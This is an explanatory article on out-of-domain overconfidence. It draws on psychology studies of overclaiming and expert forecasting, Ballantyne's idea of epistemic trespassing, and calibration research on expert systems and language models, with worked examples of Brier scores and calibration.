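# Out-of-domain overconfidence in human experts and expert systems

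## What does it mean to be overconfident outside one's domain?

Out-of-domain overconfidence occurs when a person or machine that is reliable on one kind of question answers another kind with the same confidence but much less accuracy. Psychologists know it from studies of professional judgement, philosophers from debates about expertise, and computer scientists from programs that fail on inputs their builders did not anticipate.

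*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) gives the example of Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes (one of them for peace), who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested these claims and found no such benefit, Pauling accused them of fraud. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes a comparable failure in MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis about as well as specialists did. If a doctor entered cholera bacteria in the intestine, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else, although the patient would most likely die long before the course ended.

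### The basic terms

A *domain of competence* is the class of questions that a person or system answers reliably, regardless of job title or product description. Ballantyne similarly defines a field as a set of questions, possibly a very narrow one, and an expert in it as someone with enough evidence to answer those questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. He adds that when people call someone an expert on a whole profession or discipline, they are normally describing social standing. Ballantyne's definition is based on the expert's evidence and skill, while the one used here is based on the record of answers, which can be kept for a machine as well as for a person. The two definitions usually agree, but Ballantyne counts Newton as an expert on the physics of his day even though many of Newton's views were wrong.

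An *out-of-domain question* is any question outside that class. An extreme case is a question about a foil, an invented name or concept that a tester includes to see whether the respondent claims to know it. Ballantyne uses the term *epistemic trespassing* for an expert in one field passing judgement in another without the evidence or skills that field requires.

*Expressed confidence* is how sure an answer sounds or says it is, in words, tone or a number. When it is a number, one can check it. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, so that of all the answers a forecaster gives at 70%, about 70% should turn out correct. In symbols, for every confidence level *p* in use,

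P(answer is right | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*.

People are *overconfident* when their stated confidence is higher than the share of their answers that are right. They readily show this even within their own field. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that when people give a range they are 90% sure contains the true value, it does so as little as half the time.

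*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three ways psychologists use the word: overestimating one's own performance, overplacing oneself relative to others, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. Someone who is 90% sure of each of ten answers but gets only four right is too certain of the individual answers and, by adding up those probabilities to expect nine correct, overestimates the score by five. A famous chemist may be right that he knows more about vitamins than most people do, and so not overplace himself, but still be far too sure of what vitamins cure. Moore and Healy also found that on difficult tasks, people overestimated their own performance even while wrongly believing that they did worse than others.

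### Being right, being sure and sounding authoritative

Accuracy, confidence and the appearance of authority usually occur together, so people use one as a sign of another, but one can be present without the others.

One language model (a program that generates text by predicting how a passage continues) can be more accurate than another but worse at judging how likely its answers are to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared fifteen models by their Brier scores. This score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score of the models, 0.103. Since the Brier score also rewards accuracy, a less accurate model can score better only if its stated confidence more closely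 matches which of its answers are right and wrong. Five of the fifteen models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence every time.

The appearance of authority is further removed from a system's own confidence because it also depends on the reader. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. They then showed people only the question and the model's written explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In their illustrative example, the model gave a wrong answer with an internal confidence of 46%, while the reader thought it was 95% likely to be right. Readers in the experiments generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers, and longer explanations made them more confident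 even when the answers were no more accurate. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all old by now, so the size of the gap may well have changed, but the distinction between what a model computes and what a reader infers does not depend on these models.

Kahneman and Klein (2009) point out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that subjective confidence often depends much more on the consistency of the available information than on its quality. Flimsy, repetitive evidence can therefore feel conclusive. The person who holds it then speaks too assertively, and listeners believe more than they should.

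### Hard questions and questions outside the domain

A question can be hard without being out of domain. A good poker player cannot know the next card but can estimate the odds well, and Kahneman and Klein count poker among the activities where people develop real skill despite the uncertainty. On a question like that, "60% sure" can be an expert answer. An out-of-domain question calls for a different kind of doubt, about whether one's knowledge and methods apply to it at all.

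*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty about which known label fits an input from uncertainty about whether the input belongs with the training data at all. Suppose an image classifier was trained only on pictures of cats and dogs. A blurred photograph of a small furry animal is a hard case inside its domain, and the classifier may reasonably give each label a probability near 50%. A photograph of an airplane is outside the domain, but the classifier may still label it "dog" with high confidence if the airplane shares the features that separate dogs from cats. Confidence alone therefore doesn't show whether a question lies inside the domain.

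The classifier has trouble noticing the boundary of its domain because nothing in its training rewarded it for learning what sets cats and dogs apart from airplanes. People have trouble partly because the boundary seldom runs along the edge of a profession. Kahneman and Klein think professionals are, as a rule, skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others, which they call "fractionated expertise". Auditors can be good with hard data such as accounts receivable and much weaker on signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its stock is underpriced. The boundary is hard to notice in both cases because the professional does both tasks at the same desk and with the same vocabulary, often while studying the same company.

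People cannot learn much about the limits of their expertise through introspection. Kahneman and Klein find no subjective marker that separates intuitions based on long practice from those based on crude rules of thumb. They add that observers also have difficulty finding these limits.

Klein's research, however, deals with experts who often do see where their domain ends. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. They work with standard methods and clear feedback, their errors have direct consequences for them, and they know that someone else is the right person to ask. On Klein's view, noticing that a case is anomalous is itself part of expertise. Out-of-domain overconfidence is therefore a common failure, but its frequency depends on working conditions, and it is probably not a fixed feature of the expert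 mind.

### A worked example: 100 questions

Suppose an expert answers 100 questions, 90 inside their domain and 10 outside it, and says "90% sure" every time.

| Questions | Number | Right | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-domain | 90 | 86 | 95.6% | 90% | −5.6 points |
| Out-of-domain | 10 | 4 | 40% | 90% | +50 points |
| All | 100 | 90 | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

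Over all 100 questions, the expert looks perfectly calibrated. Inside the domain, the expert is slightly underconfident, with 86 right answers where "90% sure" implies 81. Outside it, the expert got four right where the same confidence implies nine. The five extra right answers inside the domain offset the five missing outside it, so the overall figure does not show that the expert was overconfident by 50 percentage points outside the domain.

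The numbers in this example were chosen to cancel exactly, but the weakness is general. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) shows that any respondent who always states a confidence equal to their overall accuracy has a calibration error of exactly zero, while telling the listener nothing about any single question. Suppose a second expert with the same 90 right answers says "96%" on the in-domain questions and "40%" on the others. This expert is also calibrated, to within rounding, and is far more useful because the listener knows which answers to check. The two experts have nearly the same overall calibration error, but the second has a better Brier score, about 0.062 compared with 0.090 for the first.

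Calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If half of the first expert's questions came from outside the domain, and the expert's accuracy on each kind of question stayed the same, the expert would get only about 68% right, and the same "90% sure" would be 22 points too high. A good calibration record in one setting is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in a setting where people ask different questions.

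A person with one question needs to know how often answers to similar questions are right at the stated confidence, a requirement described in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024). In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) explain that a language model could be systematically overconfident about citations for theorems in functional analysis and underconfident about state capitals, yet still be perfectly calibrated on average. Their remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration within each of many groups of questions, which may overlap. In the worked example, this would mean checking each row of the table separately. The method's weakness is that somebody has to choose the groups, so a group nobody thought of goes unchecked.

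Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, tried to find miscalibration without choosing groups in advance. Their method computes the difference between outcome and stated confidence on each question, learns which questions tend to have errors in the same direction, and averages the differences over those neighbours. They applied it to twelve language models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. That region held on average 41% of the test questions, so the hidden failure often covered a much larger share of questions than the 10% in the example. However, the models were base models, without the later training that turns them into chat assistants, and the regions are groups of questions with similar errors, which need not match any subject a person would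 name.

*Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) asked twelve models to state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Their calibration was markedly worse on questions specific to a language than on general ones. The error measure counts both overconfidence and underconfidence, so this result alone does not show that the models were overconfident.

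### How machines produce a confidence signal

What a machine's confidence means depends on how its builders made it.

Rule-based expert systems such as MYCIN consist of handwritten rules, each of which triggers an action when its pattern matches facts in the database. MYCIN attached measures of uncertainty to its diagnoses, though McCarthy notes that these were not probabilities. Such measures can reflect only the rules that exist, so a missing rule about keeping a cholera patient alive does not lower the reported certainty.

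Fitted statistical models get their behaviour from examples. A classifier computes a score *z* for each label it knows, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(label *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The largest of these numbers commonly serves as the model's confidence. The numbers must add up to one across the known labels, so the cat-and-dog classifier has to divide that total between "cat" and "dog", even for the airplane.

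Researchers can get a confidence figure from a language model in several ways. They can ask it to state a number, have it judge whether its own answer is true and read off the probability it assigns to the word "true", or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. The stated number is the easiest to obtain but perhaps the hardest to interpret. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper that favours a different kind of model, objects that the stated number is itself generated text, and that training has taught the model how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do.

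Matta and colleagues compared the three methods on 1,500 short factual questions, mainly using one open Qwen model. The stated numbers and the true-or-false probabilities were both mostly close to certainty whether or not the answer was right, with calibration errors of 0.78 and 0.70, where zero is perfect. Agreement between sixteen repeated answers had an error of only 0.25 and was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But a model that gives the same wrong answer sixteen times still gets a confidence of 100% by this method.

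## Why do human experts overreach?

People judge whether they know something partly by searching their memory for it and partly by how much they believe they know about the subject. This belief is often useful, since someone who has studied biology probably does know a given biological term. But it can grow faster than the person's actual knowledge, and much of the research on why experts overreach is about the gap between the two.

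### Claiming to know things that do not exist

The psychologists Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning looked for the gap between claimed and actual knowledge by using foils, which are invented items that nobody can know. Their 2015 paper, *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, contains five studies with a total of 570 participants, according to Fradera's *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (2015).

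The first studies were about personal finance. One hundred people rated their general knowledge of the subject and then how well they knew 15 specific terms. Twelve of the terms were real, such as "Roth IRA" and "home equity". The other three, "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit", were made up. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the made-up terms, regardless of how much they actually knew about finance.

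In the second study, which covered several subjects including biology, literature and philosophy, people overclaimed mainly in the subjects they thought they knew well. Fradera notes that this pattern remained after the researchers controlled for overall confidence in one's general knowledge, so a general habit of claiming to know everything doesn't seem to explain it. Someone who feels expert in biology but not in philosophy will therefore tend to claim to know invented biological terms but not invented philosophical ones.

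People who considered themselves experts don't seem to have claimed knowledge just to impress the researchers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes a third study, in which researchers warned 49 participants that some of the terms were made up. The warning made participants more willing to say that they had never heard of a term. But self-described experts still claimed to know more of the made-up terms than the others did, even though anyone trying to impress the researchers would now do best by spotting the fakes.

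The fourth study provides the best evidence that feeling like an expert causes overclaiming. It randomly assigned people to take an easy quiz about famous US cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. People who took the easy quiz came away more confident in their knowledge of geography than the other two groups. They were then more likely to claim familiarity with places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. The easy quiz can't have taught them anything about Cashmere, so the most likely explanation is that they saw themselves as more knowledgeable.

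Fradera suggests that an invented word such as "meta-toxin" sounds faintly familiar because it resembles real words such as "metabolic". A person who feels knowledgeable about biology may conclude that they have met the term before, while a person who feels ignorant of biology may put the familiarity down to chance.

Claiming to recognize a term is very different from giving bad advice about it. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* reports only a medium-sized correlation between overclaiming and confidence, and suggests that a feeling of knowledge could produce both, so one may not cause the other. Some people also tend to say yes to any term, real or invented, and researchers have to separate this tendency from a failure to tell the two apart. Also, the "experts" in the 2015 studies were people who rated their own knowledge highly.

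### Knowing a subject and feeling like an expert in it

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, found that people who actually knew more about a topic were less likely to claim knowledge of invented terms in it. They pooled 17 of their own studies, compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and ran an experiment that manipulated expertise. Knowledge reduced overclaiming most among people who saw themselves as experts, who are also the people most prone to overclaim.

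The less knowledgeable participants tended to deliberate over whether they knew a term, and may have wrongly convinced themselves that they did. The more knowledgeable ones judged more automatically and recognized terms more accurately. This goes against the common advice to think harder before claiming to know something, because people who think harder can invent a plausible meaning for a term that has none.

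However, Atir and colleagues call the protection "modest". Malina (2025) reports in *WSB's Stav Atir Explains Why We Claim to Know the Unknowable* that about 39% of physicians in one study claimed to know at least one nonexistent medical term. That percentage depends on how many nonexistent terms each physician saw, since each one is another chance to overclaim, but it shows that medical training does not remove the problem.

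Beginners are a different case, because their confidence can rise faster than their knowledge. In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, published in *Management Science*, Atir and Dunning compared students before and after introductory courses. Over a semester of introductory finance, students' claimed knowledge of invented financial terms rose by 56%, compared with 8% for students in a class on another topic, according to INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (2025). The finance students also became more confident that they could answer questions about the invented terms, even when they had an incentive. The researchers found the same effect in a course on psychology and law, and those students' overclaiming was still elevated two years later.

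Students who take finance may differ from students who don't, so the researchers also ran two experiments with random assignment. Participants imagined themselves in a consulting job and received a short lesson on either GPS or an unrelated topic. Those who learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real GPS material the lesson hadn't covered, after the researchers controlled for their test scores on it. This is probably the paper's most useful result for understanding out-of-domain confidence, because the material was real and the trainees had never studied it.

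Atir and Dunning say the effect occurred because the lesson made people feel more expert and gave them a rough framework that unfamiliar terms seemed to fit. A student who knows what a rate and a deduction are can easily guess what a "fixed-rate deduction" would be, and may then mistake the guess for knowledge.

The three papers fit together if feeling like an expert and being one have opposite effects. Let *S* be how expert people feel and *K* how much they know. As a rough illustration,

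overclaiming = *aS* − *bK*,

where *a* and *b* are positive. Learning normally raises both *S* and *K*. If a course raises *S* by *s* points for every point of *K*, overclaiming changes by *as* − *b* for each point learned, so it goes up when *s* is greater than *b*/*a*. An introductory course seems to raise *S* a lot and *K* only a little. Years of further study can then raise *K* without making the person feel much more expert, which brings overclaiming down again. The formula leaves out the rough framework, which lets a little knowledge add to overclaiming directly.

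Carmen Sanchez and Dunning describe a similar pattern, the "beginner's bubble". Complete beginners aren't overconfident, but people with a little experience become very overconfident, and their skill catches up only later. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, Sanchez applies this to medicine. She worries about doctors with some experience, because a new doctor asks a colleague when unsure and a very experienced one usually knows the answer.

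An expert who has read a little about a neighbouring field may be like a student finishing an introductory course, who knows the outline of the subject and feels strongly that they are good at this kind of thing. That would explain a good deal of overreach, but these experiments measured how expert people felt in the subject itself and did not test whether a reputation earned in one field raises confidence in another.

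Teaching can reduce overconfidence, at least within a course. In *Opportunities for Self-Evaluation Increase Student Calibration in an Introductory Biology Course*, 290 students practised recalling the material and heard about people's tendency to overestimate themselves. They were better calibrated on the first exam than 251 students in another section, but that section had a different instructor, which may explain some of the difference. The exam also covered what the students had studied, so the result does not show that they became better at judging what lay outside the course.

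### Being wrong with confidence inside one's own field

The limits of a person's competence can also change over time without the person noticing. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil asked people how well they could explain various phenomena, then had them write out full explanations. After writing, people realized they understood less than they had thought. People with more education initially judged themselves accurately on familiar everyday topics but overrated how well they could explain topics from their own college major.

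Fisher and Keil attribute this overconfidence to forgetting. Graduates remember having understood the subject but don't notice how much detail they have since forgotten, so they overestimate what they still know. The experts in their study were people with a college degree in the subject, so the finding applies more clearly to someone who studied chemistry twenty years ago than to a working chemist.

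*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers. But when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as nonexperts who were wrong. They also did about as poorly as nonexperts on resolution, a measure of how well a person's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

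Resolution is one part of the Brier score, which can be broken down as

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + *ā*(1 − *ā*).

Here *ā* is the share of all answers that are right, and calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Resolution is the average of (*a*ₖ − *ā*)² over all the answers, where *a*ₖ is the accuracy within each group of answers given with the same stated confidence. The expert in the earlier example who said "90% sure" a hundred times has a resolution of zero, because all those answers fall into one group. The expert who said "96%" inside the domain and "40%" outside it has a resolution of about 0.028, which accounts for the whole difference between their Brier scores.

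Low resolution, meaning that an expert sounds much the same when right and when wrong, is a more serious fault for the person asking than consistent overconfidence. A listener can correct for an expert who is always 20 points too sure by subtracting 20, but no such correction will show which answers to check when resolution is low.

Researchers disagree about whether experts are overconfident in general, partly because they measure different things. *Are experts overconfident?* (2023), an interdisciplinary review, sorts the studies by how they define experts and overconfidence. Experts of every kind overestimated how precise their estimates were, as nearly everyone does. People classed as experts by experience or job title typically overestimated how often they were right, while results were mixed for people who had shown their knowledge on a test. In the few studies that asked experts to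 compare themselves with others, the experts tended to rank themselves too low. A job title is therefore a worse guide than a test score, which supports defining a domain of competence by the record of answers.

### Forecasters inside and outside their speciality

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock compared experts' forecasts inside and outside their own areas and reported the project in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes it as the first large-scale exercise in geopolitical forecasting. Tetlock followed 284 experts for about 20 years and collected 82,361 probability estimates, according to AAI Foresight. The experts averaged more than 12 years of senior experience in their specialities.

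A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, holding steady or gaining strength at the next election. Forecasters rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, as Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock could then check how often events happened when forecasters considered them likely.

According to CXO Advisory, the average expert had almost no advantage over the average "dilettante", Tetlock's name for a professional forecasting outside their own speciality. Both did better than undergraduates. Experts overestimated the chance of rare events more than dilettantes did, and they were also more inclined to overestimate the chance of change. People who forecast well in their own areas also tended to forecast well outside them.

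The experts' forecasts were probably no less reliable outside their field because they were not very reliable within it, so the result doesn't show that leaving one's field is harmless. Many of the forecasting questions were outside the experts' domain of competence even when they concerned a country the experts had studied for decades. A specialist on South Africa can know its parties, laws and history very well and still not know who will govern it in five years. Knowing the subject made the experts feel able to predict its future without making them much better at it.

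The experts were overconfident. AAI Foresight reports that 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and that 25% of the "sure things" did not. Macmillan Learning gives a much harsher summary of more than 27,000 of Tetlock's expert predictions, with an average confidence of 80% and fewer than 40% correct. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because it is odd for three quarters of the sure things to happen when fewer than 40% of predictions made with an average confidence of 80% came true. The figures probably cover different sets of forecasts or use different definitions of success. AAI Foresight's are easier to interpret because it specifies which forecasts they cover.

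Experts also had ways to stay confident after a failed prediction. Some who had predicted that Quebec would separate from Canada noted afterwards that the separatists had almost won. Experts can say this about nearly any close result, so those who do so freely will learn little from being wrong. CXO Advisory also reports that more overconfident forecasters tended to be more prominent in the media.

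None of this justifies ignoring experts. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts are bad, others are worse, and even simple algorithms do better than the experts. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours, in *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, that using his book to dismiss expert opinion on the consequences of Brexit was a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

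### What feedback can correct

Kahneman and Klein offer an explanation for why experience produces skill in some occupations and only confidence in others. They set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those regularities. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition and usually the second too, since forecasters learn the outcome only years later, after much else has changed.

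An early twentieth-century physician reportedly had a reputation for spotting typhoid before its symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so he was infecting the people whose illness he predicted. Each new case made him look more skilled. Feedback like this is worse than none because it reinforces the mistake.

Weather forecasters get quick, clear feedback. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow finds out within a day whether it rained, and then faces a very similar question. The forecast is also a number, so nobody can reinterpret it later. A 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found weather forecasters well calibrated. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites this work as evidence that a lot of practice with clear, immediate feedback can reduce overconfidence. It contrasts forecasters with police officers,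 who become more confident in their ability to detect lies as they gain experience. An officer who wrongly believes a suspect may never learn of the mistake.

Physicians, too, often don't learn that a diagnosis was wrong, because the patient may recover anyway or go to another doctor. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 69 residents each worked through 12 cases. They got 341 diagnoses right and 473 wrong, or about 42% correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.18 on average. The results imply that they were about 70% sure when right and 53% sure when wrong, so their confidence was only a weak guide to whether they were right.

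About half of the residents received feedback, which did not significantly reduce their overconfidence. They became less sure of the diagnoses they got right and stayed about as sure of the ones they got wrong. A dozen cases is far fewer than the forecasts a weather forecaster makes in a career, so this doesn't show that feedback can't work in medicine. The cases were also hard, and Moore and Healy found that people tend to overestimate themselves on hard tasks. Any difference in overconfidence between these residents and weather forecasters could therefore come from the difficulty of the questions as well as from feedback.

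Experts may also resist feedback because it threatens their view of themselves. Rutgers' *Expertise as a Liability?* describes research in which experts became more overconfident after negative feedback. Experts who first wrote a short paragraph about their values showed less of this effect and learned more from the feedback. This suggests that an expert's standing can make it harder for them to learn from being wrong.

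Tournament chess shows that even excellent feedback may not be enough. Every serious player has a public Elo rating, a number that goes up after wins and down after losses. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 players from 22 countries who had played in tournaments for 18.8 years on average. They said that their true ability was, on average, 89 points higher than their rating. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score

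1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game. For *d* = 89 this is about 0.63, so these players believed that they would beat an equally rated opponent by nearly two points to one. Some might have been improving quickly and right to think that their rating was out of date. But a year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

In the chess study, the lowest-rated players overestimated themselves the most and the top-rated players were calibrated. Justin Kruger and David Dunning made this pattern famous in 1999. In their studies, people who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, although their scores put them at the 12th. Dunning's explanation is that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to notice that they lack it. For example, someone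 who doesn't know the rules of grammar can't use them to find their own mistakes.

Critics object that simple statistics could produce much of the same pattern, even if weak and strong performers were equally good at judging themselves. Suppose people's estimates of their percentile follow

estimate = *m* + *b*(*x* − 50),

where *x* is their actual percentile, *m* is the average estimate and *b* is how closely estimates follow actual results. People tend to rate themselves above average, so let *m* be 60. Estimates follow results only loosely, so let *b* be 0.3. The bottom quarter, whose average percentile is 12.5, will then place themselves at about the 49th percentile and overestimate by 36 points. The top quarter, at 87.5, will place themselves at about the 71st and underestimate by 16. The same formula applies to everyone, so the example doesn't assume that weak performers have any special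 blindness.

One reason *b* is less than 1 is regression to the mean. A test score is partly luck, and the people with the lowest scores had more bad luck than average. If someone had an unusually bad day, an estimate based on their normal ability will look too high, even though it may be sensible.

However, the pattern remains when luck has little influence on the measure of skill. A chess rating reflects many games, so one bad day can't explain an 89-point gap. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* calls the chess results perhaps the strongest evidence yet for the effect. *Characterizing illusions of competence in introductory chemistry students* also found the pattern among more than a thousand students in nine course sections, at several points in a semester.

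This reply is convincing about the pattern but less so about Dunning's explanation, because a reliable test can show that weak performers overestimate themselves without showing why. *The unskilled-and-unaware problem and performance feedback* studied typing, a task in which people hardly need special insight to recognize a mistake. Without feedback, many people overestimated their performance, whether they typed well or badly. Learning how others had done improved their predictions as much as learning their own results. The participants seem to have lacked a standard of comparison more than the ability to judge.

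*Overconfidence is universal?* measured the tendency to rate oneself above average in four populations and found that it varied with incentives, the information people had, and the population. So the size of the Dunning-Kruger pattern in one group does not reliably predict its size in another.

An expert who answers a question from another field may, like a low-rated chess player, lack the knowledge needed to notice errors. Unlike the chess player, the expert has no public rating in the new field to check against. The expert does have some advantages, such as experience of how complicated a subject can be and a habit of checking sources. There is very little evidence about experts answering such questions, so it is unclear whether these advantages make up for the missing knowledge.

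### Experts on another field's questions

Even research on epistemic trespassing has often tested people other than the experts who overreach. Ballantyne and Dunning's *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* describes a survey of when non-experts dismiss scientists' conclusions on topics such as vaccines and nuclear power. People who knew little about how the scientific method limits what scientists can claim were much more dismissive. The paper gives no measurements of experts who overreach in someone else's field, only the example of Pauling and an argument about interdisciplinary research.

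Tetlock's dilettantes are a closer match, since they were professionals working outside their speciality. But their questions were still about politics and economics, which are much closer to their own fields than cancer treatment is to chemistry.

Hansson, Buratti and Allwood (2017), in *Experts' and Novices' Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, surveyed 380 researchers with doctorates and 401 students in history, medicine, physics and psychology at Swedish universities. In their second study, participants estimated how much they knew of everything there is to know in various areas. For their own discipline, researchers estimated 25.9% on average and students 16.2%. For other disciplines, researchers estimated 8.3% and students 9.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

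So having a doctorate did not make people think they knew more about other fields than first-year students did. The first study had a similar result, with 12.0% for researchers and 10.0% for students. The second study is more reliable, because the first asked people how much they did *not* know, but its averages make sense only as amounts known. In the second study, medicine was the only discipline in which researchers rated their knowledge of other fields higher than students did (10.9% compared with 8.2%), and that difference was not significant by itself.

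Physics researchers and students, taken together, put their own knowledge of other disciplines at only 5.5%, although physicists are often accused of thinking that other subjects are easy. But they also thought that about 49% of everything there is to know in the other disciplines was already known, compared with about 40% in physics. The survey doesn't show whether this reflects respect for what other fields have achieved or a belief that those fields have less left to discover.

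These results are some evidence against the idea that experts generally think they know everything, but weaker evidence about what experts do when asked a question. Only about a fifth of those invited completed the survey, and Hansson and colleagues did not test whether anyone's self-assessment was accurate. They also note that people take more into account when they judge their knowledge of a whole area than when they judge a single item. A physicist may say she knows 5% of medicine and still be quite sure about a particular drug. To find out how common that is, researchers would have to give experts specific questions from other fields, ask how sure they are of their answers, and compare them with people who know equally little about those fields but have no expertise elsewhere.

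## When may an expert answer a question outside the field?

Psychologists study why experts overreach, while philosophers ask what experts should do when they notice that a question lies partly or wholly outside their field. Much of the recent philosophical debate starts from Ballantyne's account of epistemic trespassing.

Linus Pauling had plenty of the evidence and skill that Ballantyne requires of an expert, but only in chemistry. Judging whether large doses of vitamin C help people with cancer also requires two things that knowing the vitamin's chemistry doesn't provide: results from clinical trials, and the skill to tell whether patients improved because of the vitamin or for some other reason.

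Ballantyne thinks a chemist may look into cancer treatment but should not hold confident opinions about it without the evidence or skill to support them. If such an opinion turns out to be true, the chemist was lucky. A mistaken opinion can also harm people who trust the chemist's reputation, and it can take up the time of the real experts who have to correct it. Pauling's campaign benefited the makers of vitamin C tablets, who helped pay for it and earned fortunes from supplements.

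### Questions that need more than one field

Pauling's case is easy to recognize because chemistry and cancer medicine are so far apart. Ballantyne thinks a less obvious kind of trespassing is much more common. It happens with what he calls "hybridized questions", which people can answer well only by combining evidence or skills from two or more fields. To find out what killed the dinosaurs, for example, researchers need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography.

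A question can also become hybridized over time. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers mostly treated free will as a matter for conceptual analysis and thought experiments. Neuroscientists and psychologists have since produced evidence that bears on it. A philosopher who in 1975 was an expert on whether people are free could therefore be trespassing today, even if they have forgotten nothing and still use the same method.

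When two fields share a question, an expert in one can lack the other's evidence, its skills, or both. A chemist who has never looked at a clinical trial lacks both. A statistician who could interpret the vitamin C trials but hasn't read them lacks only the evidence. A chemist who has read every trial but can't tell a good one from a bad one lacks only the skills, and is probably the least likely of the three to notice the problem, because reading a lot about a subject makes people feel like experts in it.

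Under Ballantyne's principle, experts who accept an answer while recognizing that they lack another field's relevant evidence or skills have a reason to be less confident in that answer. The exception is when they also have what he calls a defence, a reason to believe that their judgement is sound despite the gap.

The principle does not require experts to use every available source of evidence. Ballantyne imagines a mechanic who can check for an engine fault with a five-minute test or with one that takes hours. If the short test is reliable, the mechanic can trust it without running the long one. But an expert who knows that a question is hybridized also knows that evidence from their own field may not be enough to answer it.

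Ballantyne does not say how much less confident the expert should be, but a simple calculation shows what the amount depends on. Let *q* be how often the other field holds evidence against answers like the expert's. Let *a* be how often such answers are right when it holds none, and *c* how often they are right when it does. The expert's confidence should then be

(1 − *q*)*a* + *qc*.

If *a* is 90%, *c* is 20% and *q* is 30%, the expert should be 69% sure. An expert who still says "90%" is ignoring the possibility that the other field has contrary evidence. In practice, someone who doesn't know the other field can only guess at *q* and *c*.

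Experts without a defence can acquire the missing expertise. When scientists announced that free will was an illusion, the philosopher Al Mele learned enough of the science to judge what it showed. Experts can also answer a narrower question that their own field can settle, or make a conditional claim, such as "if the trials are sound, this is how the vitamin might work". But narrowing the question does not always keep it within one field. Philosophers who ask only whether free will is compatible with a world governed by strict causal laws may still need the philosophy of science and experiments on people's intuitions.

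### Three defences and the evidence on transfer

Some trespassers may say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, meaning that *q* is zero. Ballantyne accepts this defence for astrology because, although astrologers know things he doesn't, he has good reason to think their methods are unreliable. For most fields, though, an outsider needs to know a good deal before dismissing the work this way. Many philosophers from other specialities have told Ballantyne that a famous problem in his own was "a complete waste of time".

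Pauling's accusation of fraud works as a defence of this kind. If the trials were worthless, doctors had no evidence against him. But he needed skill in judging trials to know that they were worthless, and that skill was in doubt.

Other trespassers may claim that their own field's evidence is so conclusive that nothing from another field could overturn it. Ballantyne replies that conclusive evidence should have ended the debate, so they need to explain why it continues. Sometimes they can, since people go on disputing well-established results. The defence fails for Pauling because chemistry alone cannot establish that patients recover.

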